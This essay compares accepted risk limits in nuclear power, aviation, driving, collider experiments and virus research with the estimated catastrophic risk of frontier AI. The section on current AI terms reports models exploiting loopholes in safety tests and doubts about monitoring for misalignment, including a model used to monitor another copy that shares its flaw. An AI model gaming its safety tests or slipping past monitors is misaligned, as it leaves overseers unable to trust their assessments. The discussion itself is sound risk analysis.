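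The public limit is 100 millirem a year. If cancer risk is proportional to dose, as is usually assumed, each year's exposure at that limit carries about a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a fatal cancer, which is 50 times Britain's broadly acceptable level. The duty to keep doses below the limit therefore matters a good deal if the assumption is right, but that is part of what the two sides dispute. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, traces the proposal to President Trump's plan to quadruple nuclear energy production as AI and data centres drive up demand for electricity.

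### How aviation divides up its risk

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) calls a failure "extremely improbable" if nobody expects it to happen in the operating life of all aeroplanes of a given type. Failures that would destroy an aircraft have to meet this standard, which regulators put at 1 in a billion per flight hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, they derive this figure from a target of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. They assume that a large aircraft has about 100 ways to fail that could kill people, and allow each a hundredth of the total.

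Suppose an airliner type has 5,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, or 375 million hours in total. A failure at the limit of 1 in a billion per flight hour would happen 0.375 times on average, so it probably wouldn't happen at all. But if 100 different failures each had that chance, the fleet would have about 38 accidents. Manufacturers therefore have to keep the chance of most failures far below the limit. AI has no shared limit on the chance of a failure.

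The FAA's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, explains how to calculate the average probability of a failure per flight hour and how to justify the assumptions and data. A manufacturer that wants an exemption has to explain why it would not reduce safety, and passenger demand for the aircraft is not a sufficient reason.

Aviation's safety system can still fail. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software that relied on a single sensor pushed their noses down. Boeing had rated a fault in that software as less than catastrophic, so it hadn't held the software to the strictest standard. After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX, which stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) standardised the criteria for assessing flight controls, engines and other systems.

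### What the same limits would mean for AI

The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the probability of catastrophe at 5%. Spread evenly over a hundred years, that is about 1 in 2,000 a year, five times Britain's limit for the public. Even a 2% probability would come to about 1 in 5,000 a year, twice the limit. Many of the people who worry about AI expect the danger to come much sooner, and a shorter period would make the annual risk higher.

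Those figures treat each person's risk separately. The British limit for accidents that kill many people at once is much stricter. It allows an accident that kills 50 people once in 5,000 years, and a common way to extend such a limit is to lower the permitted frequency in proportion to the death toll. For eight billion deaths, that gives about once in 800 billion years. HSE meant its limit for industrial sites and doubts that it applies even to burst dams, so this number has no official standing. But a regulator who reasoned this way would want the risk to be far more than ten or a hundred times lower than the researchers estimate.

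A good objection to this is that the limit, applied rigidly, could forbid a technology that saves far more lives than it takes. HSE itself points out that electricity kills people every year but saves many more, by lighting homes and running life-support machines. HSE puts the background risk of death at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. AI that halved this would cut the average risk by 1 in 200 a year, which is 50 times the limit. Doctors don't apply such a limit rigidly, since a cancer drug that kills 1 patient in 100 may be well worth taking.

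But the cancer patient agrees to the drug, and earlier trials have measured what it does. HSE's exception for exceptional reasons might cover an AI that halved the death rate, if someone could show beforehand that it would. A supporter who relies on that exception is arguing that AI is worth special terms, rather than the same terms as cars and aircraft, and that argument requires the kind of weighing that Jones and Bostrom attempt.

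### An AI that nearly fits the model

Waymo's driverless cars show how AI can meet ordinary safety standards. According to Waymo, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company's analysis found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, Fortune reported in November. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police. It also found 81% fewer injury crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), which is almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

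The evidence has limits. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and IIHS thinks the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement. One software fault could also affect thousands of cars at once, whereas drunk drivers cause crashes separately.

People can also stop the cars, and a regulator can take away one part of the service without losing the rest. On November 11, 2026, California barred the cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country but kept its service running on city streets, according to the same Fortune report. Waymo says the failures injured nobody.

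Waymo's figures are trustworthy because crashes are common. Deaths are rarer, so the evidence about them is weaker. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do.

The same method works for any rare event. If the chance of a disaster is p a year, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% when n is about 3/p. To show from experience alone that the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000, people would have to live with the technology for about 30,000 years without one.

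Nuclear engineers have the same problem. They calculate the risk of a meltdown by listing the events that could lead to one and estimating the chance of each from tests and past faults. If a cooling system and its two backups each fail once in every 100 times they are needed, all three should fail together once in a million times, but only if their failures are independent. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami knocked out most of the emergency generators.

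Experience suggests that such calculations can underestimate the risk. The NRC aims for less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious core damage per reactor per year. Worldwide, at least five commercial reactors have melted down, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. Over roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, that is about 1 in 4,000 per reactor per year. Western regulators would not have licensed the Chernobyl reactor's design, but the rate without it is still about 1 in 5,000.

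An engineer can test a pump a thousand times to measure how often it fails, but researchers do not yet have a list of the faults inside an advanced AI model that could lead to a loss of control, or a failure rate for any of them. Safeguards may also fail together. If a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another, both may have the same flaw.

### The four activities side by side

| | Driving | Flying | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
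|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst loss | Usually a few deaths in one crash | 583 deaths in the worst accident, at Tenerife in 1977 | Thousands of eventual deaths and land that people must leave | Possibly everyone |
| Accident data | Millions of crashes a year | Few crashes, and a public inquiry into most | A handful of meltdowns | Many small incidents, no catastrophe |
| Understanding of failure | Good | Very good | Good, but combined failures cause surprises | Poor |
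| Outside regulator | Licenses drivers and orders recalls | Approves each type of aircraft before it carries passengers | Licenses each plant before it runs | Some disclosure and safety rules, but no general licence |
| Insurance | Compulsory in most countries | Compulsory in most countries | Compulsory, with a cap on liability | No general requirement, and nobody can insure against extinction |
| Ability to stop | A driver can pull over | Regulators can ground a fleet | Operators can shut a reactor down but must keep cooling it | A company can switch off its own service, but can't recall a model it has published |

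Driving is the least regulated of the three older activities. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the average American's risk on the roads is slightly above what HSE would let a factory impose on its neighbours. Cars therefore offer the strongest support for the argument from usefulness, because people accept a high death toll under fairly loose rules. But that toll comes from frequent crashes that each kill few people. A single accident in aviation or nuclear power can kill many, and governments require prior approval for both.

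An American nuclear plant must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all the country's reactor owners pay into a common fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps the owners' liability at that total.

An AI disaster short of extinction might be too large to insure even if its expected annual cost were affordable. If a disaster had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people, the expected loss, at $10 million per statistical life, would be $1 billion a year, which a leading AI company could pay. But a single claim would come to $10 trillion, more than ten times the capital of all the world's reinsurers. Insurers are wary of far smaller claims, and in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from business policies.

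Even so, insurers have a method that could help. Under its terrorism insurance programme, the US Treasury asks them to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened, such as a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta. *Dark Speculation* proposes the same for AI. One team would write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, and a separate team of underwriters would estimate their probabilities and costs, repeating the process as knowledge improves. The written accounts are needed because AI's potential harms are less familiar than those of a new drug, where doctors already know what liver damage looks like and need only find out how often the drug causes it. The resulting estimates would still be guesses, though more careful ones.

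### The terms AI has now

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated frameworks for managing such risks. They describe most risk management in the industry as voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of it by law.

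Most company frameworks set capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. HSE's limits are risk thresholds, which describe how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds because risk estimates are still too unreliable.

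To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose society will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that a novice kills more than 1,000 people with a biological weapon. Ten novices try each year, and without AI each has a 1 in a million chance of success, so the yearly risk is 1 in 100,000. If a new model raises each novice's chance to 1 in 50,000, the yearly risk becomes 1 in 5,000, twice the limit. The company would then need safeguards that stop more than half the attempts. The method is clear and usable, but nobody knows how many novices try or how much a model helps them.

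The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further than the companies' promises. Companies that sign it must say in advance what level of risk they would accept and why, allow a safety margin, and hold back a model whose risks they don't find acceptable. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. However, it sets no numerical limit on risk, such as 1 in 10,000. Each company writes its own criteria and explains them to the regulator, whereas Boeing can't decide for itself how often its aircraft may crash.

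California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. HSE also uses the figure of 50 deaths, and it says how often such an accident may happen. The California law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it sets no limit on the risk.

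Company promises can also weaken under competition. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The organisers of the Center for AI Safety's November statement against the company cited that decision. The usual defence of such changes is that a careless rival might otherwise take the lead. Airlines don't need a clause like OpenAI's, because the same regulator can ground their competitors. Amodei now wants Congress to create similar powers over AI, including the power to block dangerous training.

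The best recent evidence of how well the voluntary system works comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims that their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, much as an aircraft might pass inspection because its engines were too weak to get it off the ground.

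METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. METR also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR see those examples and publish its criticism. But METR can only publish its doubts, while an aviation regulator with similar doubts could refuse to certify an aircraft.

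Waymo gets better safety data as its cars drive more miles. Progress in AI doesn't automatically bring better safety data, because models exploit loopholes in safety tests more often than they used to, as Bengio and colleagues note.

### Did aviation and medicine start this way too?

A defender of the companies can answer that nobody had these safeguards at the beginning. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and the US government didn't license pilots or aircraft until after the Air Commerce Act of 1926. *Dark Speculation* estimates that medicine needed more than a century to develop the standard terms, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that let doctors count the harm a drug does. If people had demanded today's standards in 1903, there would be no airlines, and nobody would have learned how to meet those standards.

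The history is accurate, and it is a good reason not to demand a billion-to-one guarantee from every chatbot or driverless car. It also shows that safeguards came from disasters that left plenty of people alive to learn from them. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent and killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1954 two Comet airliners broke up in the air. Investigators put a Comet cabin in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked, and engineers have designed for metal fatigue more carefully ever since.

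AI companies can learn from small failures in the same way, but not from extinction. They can learn enough from small failures to prevent extinction only if those failures are similar enough to the ones that would cause it, and a failure in a model that people can still stop may reveal little about a model that they can't. AI companies also have less time to learn than the aviation industry, which had 23 years between the first flight and the first federal law, during which aircraft remained small.

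Nuclear power is a better precedent for a technology that people feared from the start, and it began with rules. Congress required licences for private reactors in 1954 and passed a law on nuclear insurance in 1957, a few months before the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened. Those early rules had a serious weakness, because the Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear power as well as police it. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and moved the policing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The companies that sell AI models still do most of both the promoting and the policing.

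## Experiments whose authors considered a global disaster

Aviation and nuclear power became safer because people survived the accidents and could study them. Physicists and biologists have occasionally planned experiments that they feared could kill people all over the world. They could not rely on learning from such an accident, so somebody had to decide beforehand, mostly on the basis of an argument, whether to go ahead.

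### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer and a few other physicists met at Berkeley to work out how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the bomb's heat would do to the air. Most of the air is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. Teller feared that each fusion would cause more, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Oppenheimer took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton, while Hans Bethe, another member of the group, calculated whether it could happen. In a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding ignition "incredibly unlikely" and quickly convincing Teller.

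Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later wrote up the full argument. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that hot air loses as radiation, and when unsure of a number, they chose one that exaggerated the danger. The losses were still always larger. The ratio of losses to gains fell as low as about 1.6, but only at temperatures that no bomb then under consideration could produce in a large enough volume of air. Even so, they wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable".

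Häggström cites that ending as a sign that the project tested the bomb while the question was still open. But the three physicists finished the report in August 1946, more than a year after the first test, Trinity, in July 1945. The people in charge of the test relied on earlier calculations, so the later report doesn't show how confident they were on the day.

According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals about 7,000 expected deaths.

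Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that ignition was impossible rather than improbable. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent agrees that no meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure, but infers that Compton probably did give it to Buck, because Compton never corrected him. When Kent asked about the figure in 2000, Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". If Kent is right, the figure is roughly the risk Compton thought he could accept, and is no evidence of the actual risk. It is doubtful that Compton would have accepted even that, because Buck also quoted him as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to "run the chance" of ending humanity, which would rule out any risk.

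Many of the scientists saw the benefit as getting the bomb before Germany did. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, thinks this was reasonable given what they knew. But Germany had surrendered by the time of the test, and the remaining benefit was a faster end to the war with Japan.

Only a few people in a secret programme could have stopped the test. Ord objects that no outsider checked the scientists' calculations, that they wanted the bomb to work, and that a handful of scientists from one country arguably had no right to decide for everyone. He suggests that a second team could have worked on the problem independently, and a third could have looked for the best arguments against going ahead. He also points to Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected an explosion of about 5 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed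 that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. Very good physicists had overlooked a whole reaction in work they knew to be dangerous. The earlier calculation may still have been reliable, because showing that air loses heat faster than it gains it is easier than predicting the size of an explosion.

### Black holes and strange matter

Bethe also had an argument for calm that did not depend on the details of nitrogen. In a 1946 article that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists put online much later, Bethe (2020) compared the bomb with the stars. Conditions in stars favour nuclear reactions more than conditions in the air around a bomb do, yet the sun would need several million years to use up its carbon. Physicists made a similar argument from nature half a century later, when people began to worry about particle colliders.

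In 2000 Brookhaven National Laboratory started RHIC, a machine built to smash gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, written for the laboratory by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, examined three fears about these collisions. A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. It might tip empty space into a state of lower energy, which would spread through the universe at the speed of light. Or it might make a strangelet, a speck of hypothetical "strange matter" that would convert every nucleus it touched until the whole planet was strange matter.

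Physicists who assessed the collider's risks ruled out a black hole because gravity is far too weak in such collisions. The other two fears were that the collisions would change empty space or turn ordinary matter into strange matter. Evidence against both also came from cosmic rays, particles from space that have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have taken place in the part of the universe whose effects we would have noticed, and the collider would add only 2 × 10¹¹. If such collisions could change empty space, they would have done so long ago. Cosmic rays have also hit the Moon about 10²⁸ times with enough energy to be relevant, without turning it into strange matter.

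The argument from the Moon is weaker than it looks, because a strangelet produced by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might break up, while one produced in a collider could be nearly at rest. Under the most pessimistic assumptions Jaffe and colleagues considered, the Moon's survival shows only that the risk over ten years is below about 1 in 100,000. In an earlier version of their paper, they put this bound at about 1 in 10,000 and said it left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed the phrase, declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable, and stressed that theory alone was enough to rule out a disaster.

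Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rujula and Ulrich Heinz used the rate at which stars explode to bound the risk of disaster at 1 in 50 million over ten years. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, they concluded that the experiments were safe "beyond reasonable doubt" and that the machine could run safely for 500 million years. Kent points out that their bound doesn't support the second claim, because a risk that high every ten years adds up to a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in 500 million years.

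Kent mainly objects that nobody had asked how small the risk needed to be. With six billion people alive, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone means an expected 120 deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance means 60,000. He thinks no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, no matter how interesting the physics was. The table compares Compton's limit with others that Kent discusses.

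| Rule | Highest acceptable chance of global disaster |
|---|---|
| Compton's reported limit | 3 in 1 million in total |
| No more dangerous than a large asteroid | about 1 in 1 billion a year |
| Fewer than one expected death | about 1 in 6 billion in total |
| As strict as British rules on nuclear waste | about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year |
| The same, but counting future generations | about 1 in 10²² a year |

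Some people at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, discussed the asteroid rule as a possible defence. Kent rejects it because one danger doesn't excuse adding another. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could hardly excuse itself by saying that everyone alive will die within about 120 years anyway. Kent's objection wouldn't work against Bostrom's case for AI, which rests on AI reducing the existing danger, whereas a collider does nothing about asteroids.

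All these figures are upper bounds, the largest risks that the evidence doesn't rule out, and Kent accepts that the true risk may well be zero. He also concedes that research might one day save many lives in some way nobody can foresee. But the laboratory justified the experiment by calling the risk negligible, not by arguing that the benefits made up for it.

Hardly any outsider could have stopped the machine. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) explains that American law leaves federal agencies to judge the dangers of their own experiments. The government is immune from most lawsuits, and the main law that lifts this immunity lets people sue for money after damage occurs, but not for an order to prevent it. By contrast, US regulators often act when a company's product has a one in a million chance of killing a single person. Johnson wants courts to hear challenges to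 agencies' experiments, since agencies that want to run an experiment are likely to underestimate its risk.

The same dispute arose on a larger scale at CERN, which commissioned two safety reviews of its Large Hadron Collider. In the second, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays striking Earth had already produced the equivalent of 100,000 of the collider's entire programmes, and found "no basis for any conceivable threat". For slow-moving black holes, they cited the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast ones.

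Four of the five reviewers worked at CERN. One of them, Michelangelo Mangano, had also co-written the main paper on black holes that the review relied on. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), that paper's safety argument depended on eight white dwarfs, whereas the first review, in 2003, had relied on black holes evaporating, which nobody has observed. A CERN committee nevertheless called the new result "proof". Adding a second safety argument was right, but it suggests that the first was less complete than CERN had made it sound.

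### When the calculation may be wrong

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, at a conference in Oxford, put the chance of a black hole disaster at less than 1 in 10⁴⁰. Nobody should be that confident, because the chance that a physicist has made a mistake is much larger.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this thought into a formula. Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. A report gives the probability of X on the assumption that A is true. The full probability is

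P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does, then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. Making the calculated risk even smaller therefore barely lowers the total, as the third row of the table shows.

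| Calculated risk | Chance of a flaw | Risk if there is a flaw | Overall risk | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | none | – | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 |

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is a realistic, perhaps optimistic, estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals checked papers as closely as the leading journals do. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. The argument from exploding stars has around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

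The Brookhaven safety case contained a flaw. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence that collisions are harmless, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. They corrected the argument by using the Earth's age. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, but the Earth formed fairly late. From this, they put the risk from colliders below 1 in 10¹² a year.

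Ord and colleagues concluded that CERN's report shouldn't be treated as final. If society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flaw in the report was 1 in 10,000, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be "overly bold" to assume this without further argument.

That is the weakest part of their case. If a safety argument contains a mistake, the disaster is only as likely as we would have thought without the argument. Someone who thought it very unlikely that a collider could destroy the Earth might put that risk at one in a million, as in the last row of the table, and expected deaths then fall below one. The formula shows which number matters most, but not what that number is. Ord and colleagues suggest a practical remedy: finding several independent arguments, so that a disaster would require all of them to fail. The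 work on black holes came close to this with its separate arguments about evaporation, electric charge and dense stars.

### Making viruses more dangerous

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered bird flu viruses so that they could spread through the air between ferrets. People rarely catch H5N1 bird flu, but about half of those with confirmed infections have died. Experiments that give a pathogen new abilities are called gain-of-function research. Supporters say this research shows which mutations to watch for in the wild and helps people prepare vaccines. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic.

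Such a pandemic probably wouldn't kill everyone, so it resembles the dangers of industry more than a burning atmosphere does. People also have some experience to learn from. The flu that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from the early 1950s, so it probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

Experts still disagreed enormously about the risk. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby multiplied the rate of accidental infections in American high-security laboratories by the chance that one infection would start an outbreak nobody could contain. They estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic, or 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths. Fouchier replied that his laboratory had many extra safeguards, and calculated that it would cause a pandemic less than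 once in 33 billion years.

The formula is well suited to Fouchier's figure. If there is a 1% chance that he is wrong about his safeguards, and the lowest estimate by Lipsitch and Inglesby applies in that case, the yearly risk is about 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million. That is about 33,000 times the risk he calculated.

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS while it studied the risks and benefits. The National Institutes of Health hired Gryphon Scientific for the study. Its report, published in 2016, ran to more than 1,000 pages but didn't settle whether the benefits justified the risks. Gryphon had too little data on human error in laboratories to say how likely a pandemic was, so it mostly estimated how much more dangerous an altered virus would be than a natural one. It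 didn't quantify the benefits, so nobody could subtract the risks from them. The government had also never said how much risk it would accept.

Officials lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for the most dangerous proposals. The review covered only a handful of projects in the following years. In May 2024 the White House announced a broader policy, but President Trump cancelled it on May 5, 2025, the day before it was due to take effect. He suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement. They missed that deadline, and scientists complained that they couldn't tell which experiments the suspension covered.

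The government could stop this work more easily than anyone could have stopped the colliders, because it paid for most of the research. But withdrawing money doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, and Trump's order asked for a separate plan for them.

### Stopping before the first mirror cell

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Biologists had hoped to make a bacterium entirely from the reversed forms, partly out of curiosity about the origin of life and partly to manufacture drugs from mirror-image proteins, which the body breaks down more slowly.

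In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in the journal Science that nobody should create a mirror bacterium, one whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so those of people, animals and plants might largely fail to detect it. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it either. If it could find enough food whose molecules are identical to their mirror images, it might spread around the world and cause deadly infections in many species.

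The scientists proposed that nobody should make a mirror bacterium without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and that funders should refuse to pay for attempts. They gave no probability of disaster and set no numerical limit on acceptable risk. Their proposal is a strong precautionary principle, but it was fairly easy to adopt because the first mirror bacterium was probably at least ten years away. Chemists can also make mirror-image drugs without living mirror cells, so most of the medical benefit is available without the risk.

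Some signers of the warning had wanted to build a mirror cell. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards one and changed course after studying the danger. Scientists met in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September to discuss where research should stop. They disagreed about mirror ribosomes, the molecular machines that would assemble mirror proteins. These would be useful for making drugs, but they would also bring a living mirror cell much closer. The warning has no legal force, so it works only as long as every capable laboratory follows it.

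### How far the comparison with AI goes

The physicists thought the risk was close to zero, and they could support this with well-tested theories and with evidence from stars and cosmic rays, where similar processes had already occurred naturally. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a superintelligence would do, and no natural example of one. Many of them put the probability of catastrophe at 1% or more. The median researcher in the 2023 survey gave 5%, which is about 17,000 times Compton's limit. These estimates are rough, but *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that risk managers often have to work with rough estimates from experts, and that the estimates for AI are "very far from tiny".

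The possibility of error matters much less when the estimate is already high. If there is a 10% chance that the reasoning behind the 5% estimate is worthless, and the true risk in that case is 1%, the overall risk falls to 4.6%. If the true risk in that case is 20%, the overall risk rises to 6.5%. Neither changes the decision much. But the possibility of error would matter a great deal if a company announced that its new model had only a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. With a 1% chance of a flaw in the company's argument, and a 5% risk if there is one, the overall risk would be about 1 in 2,000.

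Häggström draws a closer parallel with Trinity. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". The wording resembles the end of the 1946 report, but Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had first shown, step by step, why the reaction should die out, whereas OpenAI relied on tests of what the model could do.

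A defender of AI can reply that the experiments offered far smaller benefits. The Brookhaven collider was not expected to save lives, so even a very small risk was hard to justify. AI might prevent many of the deaths that now occur each year, so a risk limit that suits a physics experiment could be much too strict for AI.

This reply is strong for the colliders but weaker for the other cases. Many of the atomic scientists believed they were keeping Hitler from being the only leader with the bomb, about as large a benefit as anyone could claim, yet Compton's reported limit on the risk was still only three in a million. Supporters of gain-of-function research say it will save lives, but the US government has twice suspended funding for it. The biologists who gave up mirror bacteria had much less to lose than an AI company does, because they had no customers, investors or close rivals.

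A short record without disaster is weak evidence of safety, because people would have about a 90% chance of surviving ten experiments that each had a 1% chance of killing everyone. We can be confident that the Trinity test could not have ignited the atmosphere, since later work on nuclear fusion confirmed that air can't sustain the reaction, but that work has no bearing on whether AI is safe.

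## Whether people who acknowledge the risk may carry on

Kate Adamala stopped working towards a mirror cell after studying what it might do, but many people who build advanced AI continue even though they say it could kill everyone.

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training an AI model. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, but didn't call it fake. He also didn't think private companies should be making such a decision alone.

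Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI to pursue the aims its developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that senior staff are generally more worried than junior ones. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amodei told CNN five days after the resignation that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading AI researchers often put the risk at 10% or 20%, and sometimes far higher.

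In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Cal Newport accuses Anthropic's staff of building what they regard as a weapon of mass destruction, of admitting that they probably can't prevent it from going off by accident, and of having no interest in stopping. He overstates the last part, since neither of the posts he quotes includes such a statement. Newport doubts that AI is that dangerous, but his charge doesn't depend on it, because someone who fires a gun they believe is loaded at a crowd does wrong even if the gun turns out to be empty.

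### What carrying on shows about belief

People who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe but keep working on it may not mean what they say. They may mean it and be reckless, which in American criminal law roughly means knowingly taking a substantial risk without a good enough justification. Or they may mean it and think their involvement makes a catastrophe less likely.

Sceptics see the warnings as a way for companies to make their products seem all-powerful, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon denied that his fears were a marketing stunt, and his conduct supports him. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he attacked OpenAI too. Coxon is almost certainly sincere, but this does not show whether the people who stayed are sincere.

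AI researchers who stay in their jobs may still believe the risk is real. People would refuse to board a plane that they thought had a 10% chance of crashing, but refusing would keep them safe. Resigning wouldn't protect a researcher, because an AI that killed everyone would kill former employees too. Researchers' private lives wouldn't reveal much about their beliefs either. A 10% chance of death over ten years is about 1% a year, roughly the average risk that HSE says people already face from all causes, and people who face it still save for retirement.

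Other evidence would separate the three explanations better:

| What to look for | If they don't mean it | If they are reckless | If they think taking part lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they say in private | Less worried than in public | At least as worried | At least as worried |
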